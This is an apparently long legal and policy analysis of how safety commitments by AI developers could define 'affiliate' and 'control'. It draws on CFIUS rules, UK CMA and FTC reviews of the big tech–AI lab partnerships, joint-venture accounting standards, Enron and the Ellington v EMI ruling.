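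The definition could also extend the commitment to companies with no real connection to the developer. Suppose a venture fund can veto the budgets of D and nine other AI start-ups. Under the CFIUS definition, the fund controls all ten, so if D's commitment covers companies under common control, D has made a promise about the conduct of nine companies it may never have dealt with. The CFIUS rules have had a similar effect, because they treat a US company as foreign if a foreign investor controls it. Pillsbury warned that hundreds of American companies might have become "foreign persons" this way without noticing. A drafter could avoid the problem by applying the veto test only to rights that D, its founders or its own funds hold in other companies.

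CFIUS also has powers that a private party lacks. It can require companies to hand over partnership and side agreements, search for deals that nobody reported, negotiate terms before it clears an investment, and penalise false statements and broken terms. A contract can reproduce some of these powers. The developer could agree to disclose its side agreements and certify that they are complete. It could also agree to pay a fixed sum for each breach, which the Treasury's 2008 rules allow in CFIUS's own agreements with investors. But an auditor still couldn't stop a deal, and a partner that hadn't signed would have no duty to answer questions.

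The rules apply only to foreign investors, so CFIUS would have no reason to examine an American developer's stake in an American laboratory. That won't change under the fast-track programme for frequent investors that officials expect to introduce in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*). CFIUS says the programme will speed up reviews without altering which deals it can examine. A commitment that borrowed CFIUS's definition of control would have to replace "foreign person" with the developer's name.

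Copying the definition would still leave out work that moves without an investment in an existing business. A foreign company that buys only a US company's proprietary software has not bought a "US business", so the purchase isn't a control transaction unless the buyer also takes the customer lists, branding and internet presence. The control rules also generally don't cover a technology licence, or a new subsidiary that hires its own staff and buys its own equipment. Pillsbury reported in 2018 that parties to US-China deals were exploring licences, joint ventures and long-term loans to postpone or avoid a filing. The statute now also covers arrangements designed to evade review, but that requires proof of intent to evade. A developer could license its model weights to another laboratory for ordinary commercial reasons, so the safety commitment would need a separate clause to keep applying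 to the weights.

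## Have regulators treated minority-owned AI partners as controlled?

Regulators have mostly not treated minority-owned AI partners as controlled. The fullest public record comes from the UK, where the merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), examined four partnerships between a large technology company and an AI developer in 2024 and 2025. It found that Microsoft had strong influence over OpenAI but did not control it. It found no significant influence in two other partnerships and did not decide the question in the fourth. The one AI deal it treated as a takeover was one in which Microsoft hired most of a start-up's staff without buying the company.

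The CMA was investigating possible harm to competition and did not consider safety commitments. But it could demand internal documents, so its decisions are rare evidence of who directs an AI developer in practice.

### Three levels of influence

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) explains the three levels of control in UK merger law. An investor has material influence if it can significantly affect a company's policy, for instance by vetoing proposals. It has de facto control if it can determine that policy without outright voting control. A controlling interest is full legal control. "Policy" means how the company behaves in its market, including its strategy and commercial aims.

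De facto control is close to control under Rule 405. Material influence is a lower threshold, more like the Fed's controlling influence or the vetoes that CFIUS counts toward control. The CMA treats each level as a range, with no sharp boundary between them. The law firm Macfarlanes explains that the CMA can review a deal when an investor first reaches one of these levels, and again when it moves up to the next.

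To review a partnership, the CMA also needs a sufficient link with the UK. In 2024, either the target had to have more than £70 million in UK turnover, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. So an investor may have influence over its partner even when the CMA says it can't review the partnership.

| Partnership | Stake | Board and consultation rights | Computing | Finding |
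|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral (May 2024) | Under 1%, if its bonds convert | No board seat or special veto | A modest share of Mistral's supply | No material influence |
| Amazon and Anthropic (September 2024) | $4 billion in notes convertible into non-voting shares | Right to consult with and advise management | Main supplier, not exclusive | Undecided |
| Google and Anthropic (November 2024) | Non-voting shares, percentage withheld | No board seat; right to consult with and advise management | Supplier alongside Amazon, not exclusive | No material influence |
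| Microsoft and OpenAI (March 2025) | Largest investor, over $13 billion | No board seat; mostly standard investor protections | Exclusive until January 2025, then first refusal on new capacity | High material influence, but no de facto control |

### Microsoft and OpenAI

The OpenAI investigation followed a boardroom crisis. On November 17, 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Two days later Microsoft announced it had hired him to run a new research laboratory. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to join him there unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and Microsoft confirmed it would hire any of them. By the evening of November 21, Altman had his job back and two of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

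Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019. The CMA had to decide whether this influence had become de facto control. It concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in Altman's dismissal and return. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the dismissal and hardly any direct contact with the directors afterwards. The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's executives and staff had also pushed for his return.

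Microsoft had few formal governance rights at OpenAI. It could not appoint a director, and although earlier agreements had let it name one, it never did. Its leverage came from supplying OpenAI's computing, which for years no other company did. It also held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control, but later described levers that Microsoft held over five critical inputs and gave examples of their use. The CMA withheld the names of those inputs from its published decision, but found that Microsoft could use computing supply to exert "a high degree of influence".

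OpenAI's independent moves decided the case. It had made a deal with Apple, raised $6.6 billion in a round that brought in Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and obtained a $4.4 billion credit line from banks. In January 2025 Microsoft also loosened its exclusivity, letting OpenAI build some computing capacity with other suppliers, mainly for research and training, but keeping a right of first refusal over new capacity.

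The CMA gave particular weight to that last change, which came more than a year into its investigation. Its decision therefore covers the partnership as it stood in March 2025 and does not settle whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI earlier. The time limit for challenging the influence Microsoft gained in 2019 had also passed. A safety commitment that tested for control on a single date would have a similar weakness, since the parties could loosen a contract just before the test.

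TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* quotes the campaign group Foxglove, which called the decision a sign that big technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to weaken the regulator. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) shows that the formal inquiry opened only a day before the decision, but the regulator had been gathering evidence for fifteen months. Foxglove questioned the regulator's motives but didn't address the evidence on control. Fortune (2024) reported that European Union regulators saw no need for a formal investigation because the partnership fell short of a takeover.

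In the finding most relevant to safety commitments, the CMA described OpenAI as the company that decides which models to develop and what research to pursue. OpenAI said that it alone divided its resources between research, safety work and products, but it said this while denying that Microsoft had any material influence over it. If Microsoft had promised that every company it controls would run certain safety tests, the promise would have covered OpenAI only if it also included companies under Microsoft's material influence. Microsoft would then have been answerable for a company it could pressure but not direct.

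### Google, Amazon and Mistral

Google has a large investment in Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's own Gemini models. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google, which Alphabet owns, had no material influence over Anthropic. Google held only non-voting shares, its loans to Anthropic could convert only into more of them, and it had no board seat.

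Google did have a right to consult with Anthropic's managers and advise them on significant business issues. The CMA accepted that such a right could help an investor influence a company, but other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests did not necessarily match Google's. Internal documents showed a lot of contact between the two companies, mostly about technical matters, and no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google. Anthropic also bought computing from Amazon and sold its models through several channels. Weil considers the non-exclusive supply and distribution agreements central to the CMA's reasoning.

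The argument about other investors is only partly convincing. Their rights don't stop Google from using its own, and under the US bank rule several companies can control the same target at once. But managers can more easily ignore one investor when others give competing advice.

The CMA learned of Google's consultation rights in April 2024, while it was investigating Amazon. The rights were in a side letter first signed in October 2022 and would not have appeared in a list of Anthropic's shareholders and directors.

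Amazon was in a stronger position than Google to influence Anthropic because it was Anthropic's main cloud provider. It had similar consultation rights, and the two companies were working together on Amazon's AI chips. Amazon denied having material influence. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) did not resolve whether it did, because Anthropic's UK turnover was too small and the CMA found no product or service for which the two companies together supplied at least 25%. The decision therefore does not show that Amazon lacks influence over Anthropic.

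Mistral, a French developer, was the easy case. Microsoft had bought €15 million of its bonds, and other investors held far more of the company. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) explains that a computing contract can create material influence when the developer depends on the supplier so heavily that the supplier can affect its commercial policy. Exclusivity and restrictions on how the developer sells its technology both suggest such influence. Mistral bought most of its computing elsewhere, and its contract with Microsoft did not require Microsoft's consent to its business decisions.

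### What investors can obtain without control

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to supply information about their partnerships. Its 2025 staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, describes what the three cloud companies received in return for their investments. The report anonymises many terms, so readers often can't tell which partnership included which right.

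Some of the rights were financial. The cloud companies held equity and had a share of certain revenues, and the developers promised to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. According to public reports, Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google.

Others gave the investor influence or a privileged position. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one required advance notice of important decisions. One person sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. In at least one partnership, the developer effectively could not release a new model itself before launching it on its partner's cloud. That term affects the timing of a release, which a safety commitment may also regulate, but it doesn't let the cloud company decide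 whether the model is safe enough to release.

Rights over technology matter most if the concern is where AI work can go. FTC staff found that several partnerships gave cloud companies access to core technology, such as models, training methods or source code, and in some cases the right to test or commercialise it. At least one partnership provided for employees to work inside the partner company, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring knowledge about the technology. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs.

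The report also quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said during the Altman crisis that if OpenAI disappeared, "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". He added that Microsoft had the rights to continue the innovation itself. If OpenAI had promised then that it and the companies it controls would follow certain safety practices, Microsoft could have carried on the same work outside that promise, because OpenAI did not control Microsoft. Extending the promise to companies that control OpenAI would still not have covered Microsoft, because on the CMA's later analysis Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

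CFIUS's covered investment category would fit these arrangements better than its control test, because the category includes investors who have access to non-public technical information, even if they have no votes.

The FTC staff did not decide whether any investor controlled its partner or whether anyone had broken the law, and said the report was not a formal legal or economic analysis. They flagged three concerns for the future: access to computing and talent, the cost to developers of changing suppliers, and the sensitive information cloud companies receive. Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) describes the report's significance as uncertain under the Trump administration, which took office days after the report was published.

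### Larger stakes, but few votes

The investments have grown since these decisions. FTC staff counted $2.55 billion from Google in Anthropic at the start of 2025. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion more, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, with $10 billion due immediately and the rest dependent on milestones. Nolan valued Google's stake at roughly $135 billion when Anthropic was worth $965 billion, which implies about 14%. Amazon does not disclose its percentage. Estimates put it in the mid-to-high teens, worth $135 billion to $160 billion, or about 14% to 17% at that valuation. These figures date from June 2026, when Anthropic was still preparing to go public.

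The Google holding described in the CMA's decision had no votes, and neither would the shares Amazon could get by converting its notes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* described a plan to give the seven founders extra votes, because their combined stake would otherwise carry little weight among public shareholders. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic also elects some of its directors. An investor can therefore put in far more money without gaining much power over who runs the company.

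Under the Fed's tiers, a main cloud provider that holds 15% of a developer in non-voting shares and supplies most of its computing would not, on that basis alone, be presumed to control it. Nolan reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains from its Anthropic position in the first quarter of 2026, $12.3 billion of them from an upward revaluation. Amazon would not record such gains on a company it consolidated, so the Fed's consolidation presumption would not apply either.

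OpenAI is a closer case by size of stake. Its recapitalisation in October 2025 replaced the capped-profit structure and left Microsoft with roughly 27% of the new for-profit company, counting convertible securities as shares. That is far below a 50% threshold, but if the stake included at least 25% of any class of voting shares, the bank statute would treat Microsoft as controlling OpenAI without further inquiry. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors, so the CMA might well reach the same answer as before. The CMA's case page listed no further step on the partnership as of June 2026.

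Microsoft committed $5 billion to Anthropic in late 2025 and Nvidia committed $10 billion, according to Nolan, and both have also invested in its rival OpenAI. A definition of "affiliate" that covered every company with a shared investor could make OpenAI and Anthropic responsible for each other's conduct.

### Hiring the team and leaving the company

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, a start-up that made a chatbot called Pi, including two of its three founders. It also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology. Inflection kept its products and intellectual property and remained a separate company. Microsoft argued that it had made individual job offers in an open labour market and had not acquired a business.

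The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) rejected that argument. UK merger law applies to "enterprises", meaning business activities, whichever legal entity runs them. The CMA found that Microsoft had obtained more than it could have by hiring people and buying assets separately, because the team arrived with shared know-how, established projects and a habit of working together, and could carry on developing consumer AI products inside Microsoft. It considered that the team and its know-how would have been enough even without the licence.

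Microsoft also pointed out that no job offer depended on anyone else accepting theirs. But it made the offers only after Inflection and its shareholders had accepted payment to waive any legal claims over the hiring. A developer with safety commitments could promise not to sign such a waiver unless the new employer accepts the same safety terms.

To show that the deal had enough of a link with the UK, the CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's product, because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. On that basis Microsoft and Inflection had 60% to 70% of UK visits to the chatbot websites in the data. So the regulator grouped OpenAI with Microsoft for one purpose in September 2024, and six months later found that Microsoft did not control it. The two decisions are consistent, because they used different levels of influence. (The regulator cleared the Inflection deal, since Pi had few users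 and posed little competitive threat.)

An ownership threshold would have missed the move, because Microsoft didn't need to buy any more of Inflection. Rule 405 would probably have missed it too, since Inflection kept control of its own technology and continued under its own management. Whether that matters depends on which company made the promise. Had Microsoft been the committed developer, its promise would have covered the team automatically, because they were now its employees. Had Inflection made the promise, it would have stayed with a company that had lost nearly everyone who did the work. (A company that former staff found themselves raises related problems.)

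Nvidia's deal with Groq in December 2025 had a similar form. Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, gave Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Groq's founder, president and other employees moved to Nvidia, while Groq continued as a separate company with a new chief executive. On those terms Nvidia meets no ownership threshold, and a licence alone does not give it the power to direct Groq that Rule 405 requires. Under the UK approach, the deal might still count as an acquisition, depending on how much of the team moved and whether the team continued Groq's work at Nvidia.

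Meta did buy shares in Scale AI, a company that prepares and labels training data. In June 2025 it took a 49% stake without votes, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work while remaining on Scale's board. The answer here depends almost entirely on the choice of test:

- A threshold of 50% of ownership interests misses the deal by one percentage point.
- A threshold of 25% of the votes misses it completely.
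- The Fed's rule presumes control, because Meta holds more than a third of the total equity.
- Rule 405 requires evidence that Meta can direct Scale's management and policies, and one director with a job at Meta would not normally be enough.

An AI developer that wanted to keep such a partner outside its commitment would therefore prefer almost any of these definitions to the Fed's.

### Is heavy dependence control in substance?

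One view is that these decisions put too much weight on formal independence. A developer that needs its investor's computers to train its next model has good reason to avoid upsetting that investor, even if the investor never makes a threat. The FTC staff's evidence partly supports this view. Spending commitments, exclusivity terms and technical differences between clouds can make it expensive for a developer to leave. One cloud company also wrote internally that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. A supplier in that position has less to lose from a dispute than a developer whose training run would stop.

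The CMA accepts that financial or computing dependence can amount to control even when the investor has no formal governance rights. It looked for evidence that the investor could determine the developer's policy, and found that OpenAI kept making choices Microsoft would not have made for it. Anthropic had split its computing between two suppliers, which limited how much either could demand.

The CMA's reasoning about who can give orders seems sound, because a supplier that can stop a training run can't necessarily make the developer carry out a safety evaluation. But the CMA was assessing commercial policy, and much of the evidence it relied on is redacted. It did not ask how much say Microsoft could have had over OpenAI's safety testing by making testing a condition of supplying computers.

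The dependence argument is also of limited use for a safety commitment. Google and Anthropic both build leading models, and Google supplies some of the computers Anthropic uses to build its own. Even if Anthropic bought every computer from Google, this would only let Google put pressure on Anthropic, but would not give Anthropic any power over Google's laboratories if work moved there. A partner can depend heavily on another company, hold its technology and do closely related work without either controlling the other.

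## Who controls a joint venture?

Joint ventures are hard to classify under both ownership thresholds and control tests. If two owners hold half each, a 50% threshold covers both or neither, depending on whether it says "at least" or "more than". Read strictly, Rule 405 treats neither owner as controlling the laboratory, even when it does exactly what they agreed, because each can block a proposal but neither can direct the company alone.

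### One company, four answers

Suppose a committed developer, D, and a cloud company, C, each own half of a laboratory. Each appoints half the directors, and both must approve the budget and the business plan. The laboratory is D's affiliate if the threshold is "50% or more" but not if it is "more than 50%". If C made a similar commitment with the "50% or more" threshold, the laboratory would be C's affiliate too.

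EU merger law recognises joint control, where two or more owners must agree before a company can take major decisions. It defines control as the possibility of exercising "decisive influence" over a business, and an owner can have that influence just by being able to block strategic decisions. Under the European Commission's 2008 guidance, the vetoes that usually matter are those over the budget, the business plan, major investments and the appointment of senior managers. An owner can have control without holding all of these vetoes or ever using one. Vetoes that only protect an investment, such as a veto over selling the whole company, don't count, and CFIUS makes a similar exception. Under the EU test, D and C control the laboratory jointly.

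A casting vote can change that answer. If D can use one as soon as the owners disagree, D can overrule C and has sole control. If D can use it only after a long series of attempts at reconciliation, the Commission may still find joint control.

Accountants face the same question when they decide which companies an investor must consolidate, or include in its own accounts. Many countries outside the United States use the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). Under IFRS 10, an investor controls a company if it meets three conditions:

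- it has power over the company's "relevant activities", meaning those that significantly affect the company's returns;
- it is exposed to returns that vary with the company's performance;
- it can use its power to affect those returns.

The standard gives research and development as an example of a relevant activity. Under IFRS 11, joint control exists when a contract requires the parties sharing control to agree unanimously on decisions about relevant activities. D and C have joint control, so neither consolidates the laboratory. Each normally uses the equity method, reporting its share of the laboratory's profit or loss on one line. If the agreement instead gives them direct rights to the laboratory's computers and makes them directly liable for its debts, each reports its share of both.

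US accounting rules normally require whoever holds a majority of a company's votes to consolidate it. A second test applies to a "variable interest entity" (VIE), a company whose votes are a poor guide to who runs it or who bears its risks. A company can be a VIE because its owners put in too little money for it to operate without further support, or because the owners as a group lack power over it or are protected from its losses. The "primary beneficiary" must consolidate the VIE. This is the party with both power over the activities that most affect the VIE's economic performance and a potentially significant share of its losses or gains. If D and C must agree on all those activities, neither is the primary beneficiary.

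Partners in a joint venture often divide the work instead of sharing every decision. IFRS 10 gives the example of two investors in a company that develops and sells a medical product. One alone decides how to develop the product and get it approved, and the other alone decides how to make and sell it. The investor that directs the activities that most affect the company's returns has power over the company. If D alone ran model training at the laboratory and C alone ran sales, D might control the whole company for accounting purposes with only half the shares.

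### Removing a consent right

Now suppose D and C each own 40% of the laboratory and an investment fund owns 20%. A simple majority decides most questions, but all three owners must approve the research budget. Research is the laboratory's main activity, so this budget largely determines what the laboratory does.

D doesn't meet a 50% threshold under either wording. Under EU merger law, C, D and the fund probably have joint control, because the fund's 20% carries the same veto as the larger stakes. Under the Commission's guidance, a veto over the technology a venture uses can also matter where technology is central to its business, which strengthens the case for joint control. Under IFRS 11, all three share control if research affects the laboratory's returns more than the decisions a majority can take. If sales matter as much as research, the accountants have to judge which decisions determine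 control.

If the owners drop the consent right, any two of them can pass a research budget over the third's objection. D and C might outvote the fund one year, and C and the fund might outvote D the next. The Commission normally finds no joint control when majorities can shift like this, unless the owners have agreed to vote together or have strong common interests. There is no joint control under IFRS 11 either, because more than one combination of owners can reach a majority. Nobody controls the laboratory, although D still owns 40% and may have as many researchers there as before.

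| Approach | 50/50, both approve budget and plan | 40/40/20, all approve research budget | 40/40/20, simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | Neither owner | No owner | No owner |
| 50% or more | Both owners | No owner | No owner |
| EU merger law | Joint control | Probably joint control by all three | Normally no control |
| IFRS 10 and 11 | Joint control | Joint control by all three, if research matters most | No control |
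| US consolidation rules | Neither consolidates | Normally nobody consolidates | Normally nobody consolidates |

D's own accounts would hardly show that it had lost the veto. Accountants presume that an investor with at least 20% of the votes has "significant influence", a weaker position than control, and such an investor generally uses the equity method, as a joint venturer does. D would still report its share of the laboratory's results on one line.

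The consent right's effect on D's power is also less obvious than the legal labels suggest, because the right makes it easier for D to block a research budget but harder to pass its own. As in the voting model for Rule 405, this example assumes that each of the other two owners is equally likely to agree or disagree with D. With the right, D can always block a budget, but it can pass its own only when both others agree, which is a quarter of the time. Without the right, D needs only one ally to pass its own budget or to block one it dislikes, so it can do either three quarters of the time.

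The consent right is better for stopping dangerous research at the laboratory, but D could more easily get a safety team funded if decisions needed only a simple majority. D would then have no control under either EU merger law or IFRS 11, so a promise that depends on joint control would lapse just as D became more able to get safety work funded.

D could also negotiate the right to appoint and pay the laboratory's managers, which might give it sole control of the laboratory. In one IFRS 10 example, an investor with 40% of the votes has power over a company because it has that right and the other shareholders can't easily take it away.

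### What Enron changed

US accounting rules once relied more heavily on numbers. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, a business could set up a financing vehicle and leave it out of its accounts if an independent investor controlled the vehicle and put in equity worth at least 3% of the vehicle's assets. The other 97% could be debt, which the business could guarantee.

In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, formed a 50/50 joint venture, a partnership called JEDI. They controlled it jointly, so Enron did not consolidate it. When CalPERS wanted to leave in 1997, Enron arranged for a new company, Chewco, to buy its half. An Enron employee ran Chewco, which paid almost entirely with borrowed money and didn't have the outside equity that the 3% rule required. Enron should therefore have consolidated both Chewco and JEDI from 1997, but did not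 admit this until November 2001. A committee of Enron's board, led by William Powers, reported in 2002 that the correction added $711 million to Enron's debt for 1997 and cut that year's profit of $105 million by $28 million.

The US accounting standard-setter introduced the VIE rules in 2003. The first version generally required whoever bore most of a vehicle's expected losses to consolidate it, which was another numerical threshold. Some banks avoided consolidation by selling outsiders notes that absorbed most of the calculated losses, while continuing to run the vehicles. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the standard-setter rewrote the test to focus on power over the vehicle's most important activities. The international board issued IFRS 10 two years later.

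Critics of these functional tests say they leave too much to judgement. Two companies with similar contracts can reach opposite conclusions, and each may have an incentive to reach the one it did. An auditor can also correct a miscalculated percentage more easily than challenge a defensible opinion about which activities matter most. When the international board reviewed its standards between 2019 and 2022, companies and auditors told it that they needed considerable judgement to identify the relevant activities and to separate real power from protective vetoes. The board concluded that the standards were working as intended.

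The critics are right about the uncertainty, but companies had already found ways around two numerical tests. Chewco is weaker evidence for a test based on judgement than people sometimes assume, because it failed the 3% rule, and applying that rule properly would have been enough to catch it. A vaguer test would not have helped outsiders who couldn't see the loan documents.

Another weakness of the accounting tests for safety commitments is that power alone doesn't count as control. Suppose D runs a laboratory for a fund at a market-rate fee, and the fund takes the gains and losses and can dismiss D at any time. Under IFRS 10, D is the fund's agent and doesn't control the laboratory. That is sensible in accounts, which are meant to show whose money is at risk, but D would still be directing AI research. A drafter who borrows the test should therefore keep the power requirement and drop the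 requirement of exposure to returns.

### The joint ventures that AI companies have formed

The best-known AI joint ventures sell and install models or were meant to build data centres. None of their announcements describes a venture that trains frontier models.

| Venture | Ownership | Who runs it | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB OAI Japan | OpenAI 50%, a SoftBank holding company 50% | Not stated in the launch announcement | Deploys OpenAI's models |
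| Stargate, as announced in January 2025 | OpenAI and SoftBank, reportedly 40% each, with Oracle and MGX | OpenAI responsible for operations, SoftBank for finance | Was to build data centres |
| OpenAI Deployment Company | Majority held by OpenAI, exact share undisclosed | OpenAI | Deploys OpenAI's models |
| Ode with Anthropic | Anthropic and investment firms, shares undisclosed | Its own chief executive | Deploys mainly Anthropic's models |

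SB OAI Japan's ownership is split exactly 50/50. SoftBank's half belongs to C Holdings. SoftBank Corp. owns 51% of C Holdings, and its parent, SoftBank Group, owns the other 49%. SoftBank Group (2025) announced that the venture had launched on November 5, 2025 to sell "Crystal intelligence", a package of OpenAI products and installation services for Japanese businesses. In February 2026, SoftBank (2026) said the venture's next tasks were to improve the product's quality and security and set up a way to deliver it.

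OpenAI owns exactly half of SB OAI Japan, so a 50% ownership threshold would count the venture as its affiliate if the rule says "at least 50%" but not if it says "more than 50%". The launch announcement doesn't cover board seats, vetoes or how the owners resolve a deadlock, so outsiders can't use it to apply the EU or accounting tests.

Stargate looked at first like the 40/40/20 example. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* named SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the investment firm MGX as the first equity investors, and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son as chairman. New Straits Times' *OpenAI, SoftBank commit US$19bil to Stargate AI data centre* (2025) relayed a report that OpenAI and SoftBank would each put in $19 billion, and that Sam Altman had told colleagues OpenAI would hold 40%, implying the same share for SoftBank. Altman also reportedly said that Stargate would act as an extension of OpenAI,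 which suggests OpenAI would have more power than a 40% stake would give it. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and SoftBank to both invest $19bn in Stargate* reported that Oracle and MGX were expected to add $7 billion between them.

The Stargate venture did not develop that way. In September 2025, SoftBank Group's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate* (2025) used the name for OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform". The Decoder, citing The Information, reported in February 2026 that the joint venture had hired no staff and was developing no data centres, and that the partners had disagreed about who was responsible for what. OpenAI tried to build its own sites but couldn't get the financing. It then made separate deals with SoftBank and Oracle. Financial News (2026) reported that under these deals, those companies would own the data centres and OpenAI would control their design.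 DIGITIMES called this strategy "control without ownership".

The largest of the later deals is with SB Energy, a SoftBank company. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reported the lease in August 2026. 李, in *软银旗下数据中心SB Energy为锁定OpenAI租户，授予估值55亿美元认股权证*, described a draft prospectus. OpenAI had signed 17 leases at the Ohio site for about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity and had invested $500 million in SB Energy. OpenAI also held warrants (rights to acquire shares) worth about $5.5 billion at the end of June, which vest as SB Energy's market value reaches set levels. In the draft, SB Energy expected OpenAI to own a single-digit percentage of the company after its planned share sale, and warned that its business depended materially on OpenAI.

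OpenAI could therefore have a great deal of influence over SB Energy while far below a 50% threshold. But SB Energy is a landlord, so if OpenAI trains a model in an SB Energy building, the work is still OpenAI's, and a commitment that binds OpenAI covers it whether or not SB Energy is an affiliate. Affiliate status would matter mainly for commitments about the site itself, such as physical security for the model weights.

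The deployment ventures of 2026 are closer to the work that a safety commitment might cover, because their engineers connect models to customers' data and systems. OpenAI (2026) launched the OpenAI Deployment Company in May with more than $4 billion and 19 investment and consulting firms as partners. It described the company as "majority-owned and controlled by OpenAI" but didn't give a percentage. Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) put the company's value at $10 billion before the investment. If the partners supplied all of a $4 billion investment in return for ordinary shares, they would own about 29% (4/14) and OpenAI would own at most 71%.

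However, the partners' shares don't seem to be ordinary. Axios reported that their profits are capped and their minimum return is guaranteed at 17.5%, and The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) describes that return as annual over five years. If it compounds, each dollar would grow to about $2.24. Investors with a guaranteed minimum and a cap resemble lenders, and both features matter under the VIE rules for determining whether shareholders bear a company's risks. These features probably wouldn't change the answer here, because OpenAI has both the majority and control.

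Anthropic's venture is harder to classify. Anthropic announced it in May with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs, to install Claude models in mid-sized companies (*Building a new enterprise AI services company*, 2026). Blackstone (2026) called it a "standalone entity" with Anthropic engineers embedded in its team. It launched in July under the name Ode with Anthropic, with its own chief executive, Chris Taylor. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*, reported that it uses Claude where possible and rival models otherwise.

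The announcement gives no ownership shares. *Anthropic Just Unveiled a $1.5 Billion AI Joint Venture* (Small, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, puts the contributions at around $300 million each from Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, and $150 million from Goldman Sachs. If ownership is proportional to cash contributed and the total is $1.5 billion, Anthropic owns about 20%. That is well below a 50% threshold, and an independent chief executive would count against control under Rule 405. Under the Fed's tiers, however, Anthropic would probably be presumed to control the venture if its stake carried votes. At 20%, business worth 2% of the company's revenues or expenses is enough for that presumption, and a firm built around Claude may well spend that much on it.

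Anthropic may soon have a second venture of this kind. *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic and the private equity firm Hg are setting up a consultancy with hubs in London and Berlin. If Anthropic made a safety commitment that covered only majority-owned companies, it could take 20% stakes in any number of ventures without extending the commitment to their staff.

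## Does a company formed later count as an affiliate?

A safety commitment may last for years, and the developer will probably form and buy companies in that time. A later company can fall outside the definition of "affiliate" for two reasons. The contract may cover only companies that were affiliates when the developer signed it, or the new company may have no legal tie to the developer even though the same people founded both. A few words in the contract can fix the first problem. The second is harder to fix, because someone has to decide when a former employee's start-up is still part of the old employer's business.

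### Duke Ellington's royalties

In 1961 the composer Duke Ellington and his family made an agreement with a group of music publishers. It named three companies, including Mills Music, and added "any other affiliate" of Mills. The publishers promised the family half of the net revenue they "actually received" from publishing his songs abroad. Foreign publishers, which were typically independent companies then, handled the songs in their own countries, kept part of the money as a fee and sent Mills the rest.

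EMI later took over Mills's side of the agreement and began using foreign publishers in its own corporate group, which kept half the money, as the independent ones had. Of every $100 earned abroad, EMI's foreign affiliate kept $50, and EMI and the family got $25 each. Ellington's grandson sued, arguing that the affiliates were among the publishers who had made the promise, so the family should get half of the full $100.

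In *Ellington v EMI Music, Inc* (2014), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, ruled against Ellington. It held that, unless a contract explicitly says otherwise, the word "affiliate" "includes only those affiliates in existence at the time that the contract was executed". The majority reasoned that parties who wanted to bind future affiliates would have said so in the contract. It also pointed to a clause that used the present tense, referring to affiliates that "were and are now" owners of the copyrights.

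The rule excludes companies that a party later buys or creates. Some of the foreign publishers existed before they joined EMI's group, according to the New York City Bar Association's *Comment on the Impact of Ellington v. EMI Music* (2017).

Only four of the seven judges accepted this reading. Judge Smith agreed that EMI should win but thought the rule was wrong because it "invites parties to create new affiliates" to do what the contract forbids the old ones to do. If EMI had set up new foreign publishers and let them keep 90% of the money, the family would have received $5 of every $100. He also didn't think the present tense settled whether later affiliates were covered, since a person who says "I have three grandchildren" isn't excluding any born later. He sided with EMI because its royalty statements had disclosed the arrangement since at least 1994, and nobody complained until 2008.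 The two dissenting judges shared his worry about evasion.

The general duty to act in good faith under a contract might stop the worst abuses. The New York Court of Appeals didn't consider that argument, because the grandson had raised it too late.

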